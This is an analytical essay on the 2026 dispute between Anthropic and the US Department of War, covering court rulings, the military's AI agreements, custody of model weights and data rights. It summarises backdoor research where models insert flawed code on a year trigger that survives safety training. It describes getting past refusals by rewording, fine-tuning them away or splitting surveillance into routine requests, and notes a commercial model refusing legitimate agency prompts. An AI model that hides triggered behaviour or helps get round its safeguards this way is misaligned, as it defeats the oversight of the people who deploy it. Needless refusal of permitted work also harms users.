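The government argued that Anthropic might also use training to hide unwanted behaviour in a future model. The judge replied that the department decides whether to deploy each new model, and that it had produced no evidence that its tests would miss such a change. This reply is stronger on the legal question than on the technical one, because tests can miss hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024.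 Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. This is a reason for caution with every developer's models, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others.

### The agreements of 2026

OpenAI chose to keep more control in its own agreement on classified networks, reached in February 2026. The company said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its models would run only in the cloud and not at the "edge", meaning on equipment in the field such as a drone's computer. OpenAI would continue to run its "safety stack", the checks it builds around the model, as it thought best, and its employees with clearances would stay involved.

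OpenAI argued that this made its limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. That seems right, since a filter, unlike a contract, can block a request as it happens. But the arrangement also gives a developer's staff and software a part in a running military system, which is close to what Michael had accused Anthropic of seeking. OpenAI also depends on others to reach these networks. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that when OpenAI signed, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

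In April Google agreed to allow the department "all lawful use" of Gemini on classified work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their technology "for lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose when the models would be available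 or what it would pay.

Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department had looked for open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies. The eight companies therefore supply different things. OpenAI develops models, Oracle mainly rents out computing power, and Google does both. SpaceX has the Grok models because it merged with xAI, and Nvidia makes chips but also publishes its own models. Reflection, a startup, had not announced a commercial product when it joined the list. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that it was unclear which products the contracts covered.

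Custody is easy with open-weight models, because the department can keep its own copy whatever the developer later decides. For the same freedom with GPT, Gemini or Grok, the department would have to negotiate with the developer.

### Does the military have the weights?

The department's announcement says that the companies will "provide resources to deploy their capabilities", which could mean handing over the model's weights or running the model as a service. Reporters had already asked about this in the summer of 2025, after the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop for its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that getting the raw weights would be "a big deal",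 because the government could do far more with them than with access to a model. Anthropic said "we do not share our model weights", while a defence official gave only a general statement about managing risk.

That answer seems to conflict with the court's finding that Anthropic provides its model to the department or a main contractor. Both can be true if a cloud company or contractor receives the weights and runs them, while military users only send prompts and receive answers. The court had to decide whether Anthropic could interfere with the weights, not where they were stored, and Anthropic could not interfere in either case.

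Google's deal similarly leaves unclear where the model's weights are kept. They could be in Google's data centre or on a military base, since Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run in a customer's own building. A commentator quoted on the careers site ClearanceJobs argued that Google had given up its veto over the model's filters, and so had in effect stopped selling a finished product and begun to supply raw military infrastructure. But a company can give up that veto and still run the model itself.

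The military has less control over a model when a cloud company holds the weights, even in a data centre that serves only the military. If the Air Force has a readable copy of the weights on its own servers, it can move the file to another base or study how the model works. It can also keep using the model after a dispute with the developer, though this may break the licence. If Amazon holds the file instead, the Air Force needs Amazon's administrators to do any of these things. A cloud company also has obligations to the developer and may have invested in it, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI.

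The government keeps control of the bombs at Pantex partly because it owns them and can prosecute a contractor that misuses them. The government has no such ownership of a proprietary model stored in a cloud company's data centre. The outcome of a dispute over the model file would probably depend on the contracts and on any emergency powers the President was willing to use.

The government's break with Anthropic hints at who controlled the copies of Claude on classified networks. In February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the Department of War six months to phase them out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful in the meantime. Anthropic could not switch off the deployed copies, so he may simply have wanted an orderly changeover. But the department might also have worried about losing its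 licence or the cooperation of the contractors who ran the model. Either loss would have mattered much less if the department had held the weights and been free to use them.

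## Settling who decides how a model is used

Even if the Department of War had held Claude's weights outright, it would have had a model that Anthropic had already trained to refuse some requests. A supplier can limit what a customer does with an AI model by contract, by running a service the customer depends on, or by training the model to refuse. Weapons makers rarely do any of these. Lockheed Martin does not sell the Trident missile on condition that the Navy not target certain cities, and the missile's guidance system will steer towards any coordinates in range.

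### Limits in the contract

Anthropic's usage policy applied to the department through companies such as Palantir, which agreed to it when they put Claude on their platforms. By January 2026, this policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit wrote that such warfare could involve Claude independently identifying a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike.

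If a customer breaks such a limit, the model keeps working. A supplier that finds out can complain, sue or stop selling. A company that sues the US government over a broken contract can normally win only money, so a court would be very unlikely to halt a military operation at Anthropic's request.

Contract limits still have some effect, because military lawyers and firms like Palantir generally try to keep to terms they have signed. The limits also cause uncertainty. An officer who wants to search a large set of phone records has to guess whether this counts as "mass surveillance", and the supplier may read the phrase more broadly.

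### Starlink near Crimea

A supplier that runs a service has much more power than one that has only a contract. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became vital to Ukraine's armed forces after Russia invaded in February 2022. Ukrainian soldiers had the terminals, but SpaceX controlled the satellites and decided where the terminals would connect.

In September 2023 the Washington Post printed an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*. It said that in 2022 Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast while Ukrainian naval drones were approaching the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He had refused an emergency request to extend it because he thought this would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed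 that coverage reached Crimea. The newspaper also corrected the extract.

Starlink did not cover the area, and Musk declined to extend it for the attack. The claim that he cut off drones already under way was wrong. Musk later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's permission, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to switch the service on.

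In July 2025, Reuters reported a separate incident, citing sources who said that Musk ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022, and that troops lost their communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, this is a clearer case of a supplier interfering with an operation than the incident near Crimea. Even on the undisputed facts, the head of a private company decided whether an army would have communications for a particular attack.

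A government that uses a model through the developer's servers depends on the developer in the same way. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had no such switch on classified networks, so the company's case depended on the other kinds of limit.

### Refusals in the weights

A developer trains a model to refuse requests by giving it many examples and rewarding it for declining some and answering others. The model also learns to refuse requests that weren't among the examples, so no complete list exists of what it will refuse. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom.

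A model's behavior is harder to predict when it follows a principle than when it follows a ban on a specific task. For example, a military planner might ask which electrical substations supply an enemy radar. A terrorist planning a blackout might use almost the same words, and the model would have only the text to tell them apart. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this kind of problem when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts.

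A trained refusal, like the coded lock on a nuclear bomb, can stop a person who physically has the weapon. But the lock opens for anyone who has the code, so the President can always have the bomb released. A refusal usually has no code, but an authorised officer can reword the request, switch to another model, or ask someone to fine-tune this one. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a tuning service, and a licence that allows it. Refusals are therefore a weak limit on a state that has the weights and engineers, but a fairly strong one on an official who can only type prompts.

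They may also be poor at stopping what Anthropic most wanted to prevent. An agency could divide a surveillance programme into thousands of routine requests, each to match two names or summarise one person's purchases. A model that saw the requests separately would have little reason to refuse any of them. This may be one reason Anthropic cared so much about the wording of the contract.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

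In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

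From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. On surveillance, he gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and a political one, that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

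Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to these limits if the department called the company in real time to ask. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court in San Francisco found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operational decisions apart from its usage policy.

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's two exceptions now conflicted with a rule for all suppliers.

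Relations also suffered over the 3 January operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the raid. Michael wrote that such questions made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the department before it took any action that he had no objection to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

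Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise Hegseth would cut it off from the department's partners and designate it a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that label with saboteurs and spies in mind.

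Hegseth also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise government orders needed for national defence. Nobody has tested in court whether it can make a developer supply a model on terms the developer rejects, or train a new version that refuses less. Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, thought the two threats were inconsistent because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger to national security. A defender of Hegseth could answer that the department wanted either an unrestricted Claude or no Claude at all, and that each threat served one of those aims.

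Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed a ban as wide as Hegseth's.

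Agencies complied quickly, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

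### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company challenged both on 9 March. Congress requires challenges under the newer statute to go directly to that court, so the challenge to the other designation went ahead separately in San Francisco.

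| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
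| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government by 2–1 |

The courts had already disagreed in the spring, when Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and the D.C. Circuit declined to do so in its case on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. The final rulings also differed on free speech and due process, with Lin finding violations of both and the D.C. Circuit finding neither.

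Lin found no concrete reason for the government's fear that Anthropic would hide unwanted behaviour in a model. She held that the law before her was aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had argued for its limits openly. Many suppliers of military software could hide an unwanted function in an update.

The statute covers manipulating a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority in Washington decided that this required neither concealment nor a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

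That reading is very broad. On this point, it would also cover OpenAI and Google, which train their models to refuse some requests. The majority also conflated the limits in Anthropic's contract with the model's own refusals. Anthropic's rules on autonomous warfare and surveillance were in the contract, and there is little evidence that Claude Gov would itself refuse such work. The refusals that the government kept citing in San Francisco came from the commercial model. Still, a model trained to respect privacy and avoid harm might refuse a surveillance or targeting request without anyone at Anthropic having planned it, so the department's uncertainty had some basis.

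The two courts accepted much the same facts about updates but gave them different weight. Because the department approves each new version, Lin concluded that a worry about future versions could not be urgent. The majority in Washington answered that the company shapes Claude again each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points seem right, since the department can reject a new version but then has to keep using an old one while other countries adopt newer ones.

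At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas said the model might still be unpredictable, and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in San Francisco that this is equally true of other developers' models, so these concerns do not explain why the department should exclude only Anthropic's.

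Lin concluded that, with the technical claims gone, Anthropic differed from other companies only in that the department no longer trusted it. She attributed that distrust mainly to the company's public criticism. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing work with it on its newer model, Mythos. The D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term that the department considered essential. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude.

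Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her opinion, she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She argued that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. According to the Clearinghouse summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this appears to be a mistake, because her reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion.

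Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind. Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better. But the majority had some basis for treating the newer law as wider, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The two rulings can therefore stand together, and the Washington designation remains in force.

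On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta is among those who support a rehearing.

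The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the panel's decision may not be final.

### A ceiling on refusals

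OpenAI's agreement of February 2026 allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement's limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or department policy already requires human control. This lets the department make the final decision on most questions that Anthropic wanted to reserve for itself.

A Pentagon document about OpenAI went further, with a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denied that the clause was in the contract it signed, and the Pentagon changed its account, so it is unclear whether the clause ever bound the company. The clause does show that someone in the department understood that a model might still refuse requests even if the contract allowed every lawful use.

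Such a clause could work like an acceptance test for any other equipment. The department might run 1,000 typical prompts through a new version and reject it if the model refused more than ten. This would be sensible for much military work. For example, an analyst who needs a translation of an intercepted bomb threat can't use a model that refuses because the text is too violent.

But a count of refusals does not distinguish good ones from bad ones. American soldiers have a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. If one of the 1,000 prompts asked for help with such a crime, a refusal would raise the model's count, and a developer under pressure to lower it might train the model to comply. A clause listing the tasks a model must perform would avoid some of this problem, but it would be harder to write because nobody can list all the tasks in advance.

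### A private veto or a refusal to sell

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, makes the argument more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters have no way to remove Amodei, as they could a president who used AI badly.

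This argument is persuasive about control exercised during an operation, as with Starlink. It would also apply to the real-time phone calls that Michael described, if his account is right. It is less persuasive about a written limit that the department had known of for years, because commanders can plan around a known limit, much as they plan around an aircraft's range. While Anthropic's restrictions were in place, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

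A promise to use a model only for "lawful" purposes also restricts the government less than it seems to. The department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite the policy. Federal agencies buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, including kinds of location data that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Analysing all of it with AI might be legal and still be what most people mean by mass surveillance. The government also partly writes the rules it promises to follow, and is usually the first to interpret them. That is equally true of missiles, however, and the usual remedy is to go to Congress or the courts, not to the manufacturer.

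Anthropic's supporters can start from a company's ordinary freedom to turn down work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The department continued the project with other companies. Even Thayer accepts that a company may "decline its business", and Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. The dispute is over whether a company can sell a model for some uses and withhold it for others.

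Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare is largely a statement about reliability, which suppliers often make. An aircraft manufacturer publishes a maximum speed, for example, and nobody considers this a veto over how the aircraft is used. But an air force may exceed that speed at its own risk, whereas Anthropic wanted the military to promise to stay within its limit. The limit on surveillance depends more on a view of how a democracy should behave. AI developers have no special authority on that subject, though people are generally free to act on such views when they decide what work to do.

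A supplier's limits harm the state more when it cannot buy elsewhere. In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so the department had reason to fear being left without one. By May it had agreements with eight other companies, so Anthropic's refusal did it much less harm. When several suppliers offer comparable models, the state seems to lose little by letting one exclude certain uses in order to keep it as a supplier. If a single company had a model the military could not do without, the state would have a strong case for demanding either fewer limits or a copy it could change itself.

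The government also did more than decline to buy. A designation under the 2018 law lets it bar other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and under Hegseth's original announcement the ban would have covered their private business too. If a state can do this to a supplier that openly refuses a term, a company that depends on defence customers has little practical freedom to refuse.

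### Custody without a say over training

In 1952 Truman could let the Air Force hold a bomb and still reserve the decision to use it, because custody and use both concerned what people did with a finished weapon. Anthropic's position was nearly the reverse of the Air Force's. It had no access to the copies of Claude on classified networks and no authority over operations. Its only influence came from decisions it made in training, before it delivered the model.

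State custody therefore removes the kind of power Musk had over Starlink but leaves the maker's training in place. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department exclude a model because of that training, but to get a version of Claude that refuses less, the department would need Anthropic's agreement. Without it, the department would need a copy of the weights, the right to fine-tune them, and engineers who could check that removing the refusals had not damaged the model.

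## Keeping a model working without its developer

After a quarrel with a developer, the Department of War might have to remove a model's refusals without the developer's help. To keep using the model, it would also need someone to test it, adapt it and eventually replace it. The armed forces have long had a similar problem with aircraft, which they own outright but often cannot repair without the manufacturer's help.

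### Aircraft that their owners could not repair

To overhaul an aircraft's navigation unit, a mechanic needs drawings, test procedures and the permitted tolerances. The manufacturer has all of these, and the government may use them only as its data rights allow. These rights are its licence to use, change and share the technical data or software it buys. GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (2006) identifies seven Army and Air Force systems, including the C-17 transport aircraft and the M4 carbine, for which the services had obtained too few data rights to maintain or buy equipment as they wished.

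The Air Force bought the C-17 without the data because it did not expect its own depots to need it. In 2001 it decided that the depots had to be able to overhaul the aircraft in a national emergency. The main contractor could not supply the data because it had never obtained the rights from the component makers. In April 2006 the maker of the navigation unit was still refusing to share its data, saying the unit derived from a commercial product. The Air Force had also left some data out of its F-22 fighter purchase to reduce the price, but it later changed its mind and had to negotiate for the data component by component.

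Both decisions were defensible at the time, because data costs money and a company may refuse to bid if the state demands too much data. But the state has the most bargaining power before it signs the first contract, which is also when it knows least about what it will need in 20 years.

The F-35 has the same problem today. Breaking Defense (2026) traces the limits on military repairs to the 1990s, when the department left most of the aircraft's upkeep to the main contractor. GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme write an intellectual property strategy, and the programme finished one in July 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025). Military mechanics still cannot repair serious corrosion without contractors, and there are too few contractors to do the work promptly. The data the programme formally receives is often out of date. Its staff have to use the contractor's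 computer systems to see the current version, much as customers reach an AI model through the developer's servers.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. Missing repair data is one cause, and a shortage of spare parts is another. The programme office now plans to spend $13.7 billion more on upkeep through 2031 than it had intended, but GAO found that the plan does nothing about the repair data, which belongs to the contractors (Defence Industry Europe, *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*). Singsit's *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production* (2026) describes a proposed agreement that covers upkeep as well as production for 850 American aircraft, so the military will probably depend on the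 manufacturer for at least another decade.

American law bases data rights mainly on who paid for the work. The department gets unlimited rights to technical data developed entirely with public money, and narrower rights when the company paid. Whoever paid, it also gets unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except "detailed manufacturing or process data". A mechanic replacing a corroded panel, for example, needs both the instructions for removing it, which are maintenance data, and the recipe for its protective coating, which may count as process data. GAO has asked Congress to clarify the rule.

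### Weights as "model data"

In August 2025 the department issued a 15-page guide for its contracting officers, *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*. The lawyer Roland Trope quotes and analyses its main passages in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026).

The guide classes a model's weights, along with its other trained parameters, as "model data". It says this data determines whether the holder can maintain and retrain the model and "modify the model's behavior". If a programme intends to retrain models or move them between platforms, the guide says, its officials should plan how to secure rights to the weights, the training data and the supporting documents. The possible aims it lists include maintaining the model without depending on the contractor, having the government or an outside partner change it, and transferring it to allies.

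The guide does not specify who would do the retraining. Trope points out that the phrase "if the program will retrain models" could refer to the developer, the department or another company. A developer might retrain its own model for a fee but refuse to give a competitor the access needed to do it. The guide also does not specify who would choose the purpose of the retraining. Trope gives the example of a model built for aerial reconnaissance that the department later retrains to pick targets for an armed drone, although the developer had understood the contract to forbid this.

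Trope suspects that the department wants retraining rights chiefly to change how models behave and escape limits that developers have negotiated. The passage he relies on is weak evidence, since it mentions maintenance first. But a licence to modify a model's behaviour would in practice let the department train away the model's refusals, whatever the passage's intent. Pete Hegseth's order of January 2026 against usage limits must have made developers more suspicious of such a licence.

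The state also needs the model's weights, as well as a licence to change them. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* explains that the Department of Defense distinguishes between access to data in a contractor's repository, delivery of the data into government custody, and the right to use it. If a contract allowed the Air Force to fine-tune a model but left the weights on the developer's servers, the Air Force could do so only with the developer's help. If it had the weights but no right to change them, it could fine-tune the model but might break the licence.

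Under the ordinary rules, the department's default rights would be narrow, because developers train their leading models mostly with private money. If the law treats weights as software, the special right to maintenance data may not cover them. The department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and other developers also used a flexible form of contract that need not include the standard clauses. The department therefore gets the rights it negotiates, and its officials are not always well prepared for this. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that three of the four Air Force weapon programmes it examined could not show how they had worked out what data they needed.

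### What the upkeep of a model involves

A file of weights does not corrode, so if the Navy stored a model for ten years and ran it on the same machines, it would answer the same questions as well as it did on the first day. The model becomes less useful because the world changes. An adversary may introduce a radar that did not exist when the developer collected the training data, or the Navy may want to use the model for a new job.

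| Task | Rights | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Permission to run tests and share the results | People who know the work well enough to judge the answers | Enough to run the model |
| Fine-tune it on the state's data | The weights, a licence to change them, and agreement on who owns the result | Engineers with security clearances, and people to prepare the data | From a little more than running it needs to over ten times as much |
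| Install a newer version | A contract that obliges the developer to deliver it | Testers and network administrators | Enough to run both versions during the change |
| Switch to another supplier | Control of the state's own data, prompts and connecting software | Engineers to rebuild the connections, and time for users to adapt | Machines that suit the new model |

Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to fine-tuning. The one-terabyte model described earlier needs six accelerators to run. Ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, because the computer also stores information about how to adjust it. The model would therefore need 16 terabytes, or at least 84 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. Two servers with eight accelerators each should be enough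 for that. The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos has 2,560 accelerators and could do either.

Skilled staff are harder to find. Fine-tuning a model to recognise a new radar may make it worse at something else, and the engineers have to notice the decline. The model may also memorise secret details from the training examples, so the state would have to classify the altered copy and could not send it back to the developer for repair.

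Checking the delivery is simpler for a model than for a vehicle. GAO found that one contract for the Army's Stryker armoured vehicle produced at least 1,274 items of data, and programme officials were unsure whether anyone had reviewed them all. A model arrives as one set of files, and engineers can find out within hours whether it runs.

But its replacement comes much sooner. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying. Suppose a developer releases a better model every four months and the Air Force takes three months to test and fine-tune each one. Each tuned version would then be up to date for one month. The Air Force could reuse its training examples and tests on the next model, but it would have to repeat the tuning. It may often do better to install the new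 version without fine-tuning it.

### Engineers from the developers

The department currently gets much of the expertise it needs from the developers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover the department's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

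Under all four agreements, the department and the companies were to share information. The department could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the department's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed and what future ones might do. Their engineers and policy experts would forecast the risks of future models and take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials play through an imagined crisis. The stated purpose included "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

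Under an amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI's engineers would work inside the military to help government employees install and use the company's system. OpenAI could send these engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which direct American military operations around the world.

This resembles the old arrangement for the F-35 more than the one the August 2025 guide recommends. It makes sense in the short term, because nobody outside OpenAI knows its models as well. But OpenAI can recall its engineers, and a command that relies on them to fix every problem may never train its own. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. This is a fair objection to the risk forecasts, although the department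 can also ask someone else. The documents describe what the companies agreed to do but give little idea of how much of it they have done.

### Maven Smart System

A state can also lose control of the software around a model. Maven Smart System gathers data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and helps officers use it to select targets and make plans. American forces have used the system for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme that Google left. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), taxpayers paid to develop Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces and their allies.

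Contractors usually keep title to what they develop, even when the state has paid for all of it and received unlimited rights, so Palantir's ownership of Maven is not especially unusual. The department's ability to replace Palantir depends more on the terms of the licence than on who owns the system. With unlimited rights, it could give Maven's code to another company and ask it to take over. If Palantir built Maven on products it had developed with its own money, the state's rights to those parts would probably be narrower, and a rival might have to start again.

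Maven also makes it harder to replace a model. Its tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so an officer may use Claude without dealing with Anthropic. To switch to a different model, the department needs Palantir to connect it and check that the rest of the system still works. This would be true even if the department held the weights of every model in Maven.

### Removing Claude

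After Anthropic refused to accept all lawful uses of Claude, President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 gave the department six months to stop using it. The period ended on 27 August, which happened to be the day Judge Lin ruled for the company.

Some civilian agencies and their suppliers stopped using Anthropic's models within days. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for federal agencies, removed Anthropic from it on the day of the order. A contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration immediately switched to a competing model, according to evidence from Anthropic that Trope quotes. These customers already had access to several models.

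The military could not switch so easily. Claude had been the only model on its classified systems, so any successor first had to be added to those networks and pass the department's tests. Where Claude was part of a larger system such as Maven, engineers also had to adapt the software around it, and users had to find out which of their prompts still worked. Meanwhile, the United States was at war with Iran. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, had used Claude there for tasks including target identification. The six months had barely begun, so this use did not necessarily breach the President's order.

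Lin's injunction took effect in early April, and civilian agencies began restoring access to Claude. The department told her that it would keep moving to other suppliers. In mid-April Trope wrote that the removal was still under way and cited reports that the armed forces were relying on Claude in the war.

Toh and Mullins wrote on 26 October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They cite reports that the department now uses OpenAI's models more widely but is struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems. The reports they link to about the struggle date from March, so they are weak evidence of the position in October. The department has had agreements with eight other companies since May and may have made a good deal of progress. The Washington court's ruling leaves one of the two supply-chain designations in force, so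 the department still has a reason to finish removing Claude.

The slow removal shows a benefit of having models on closed networks. Anthropic could not switch off the copies there, so the department had time to look for a replacement during a war. But those copies would not improve in the meantime.

### How long custody lasts

The nuclear laboratories have much more time. The W76 warhead entered service on Trident missiles in 1978, and the laboratories and plants have refurbished it since, replacing ageing parts so that it still works as designed. A change of contractor does not interrupt this work.

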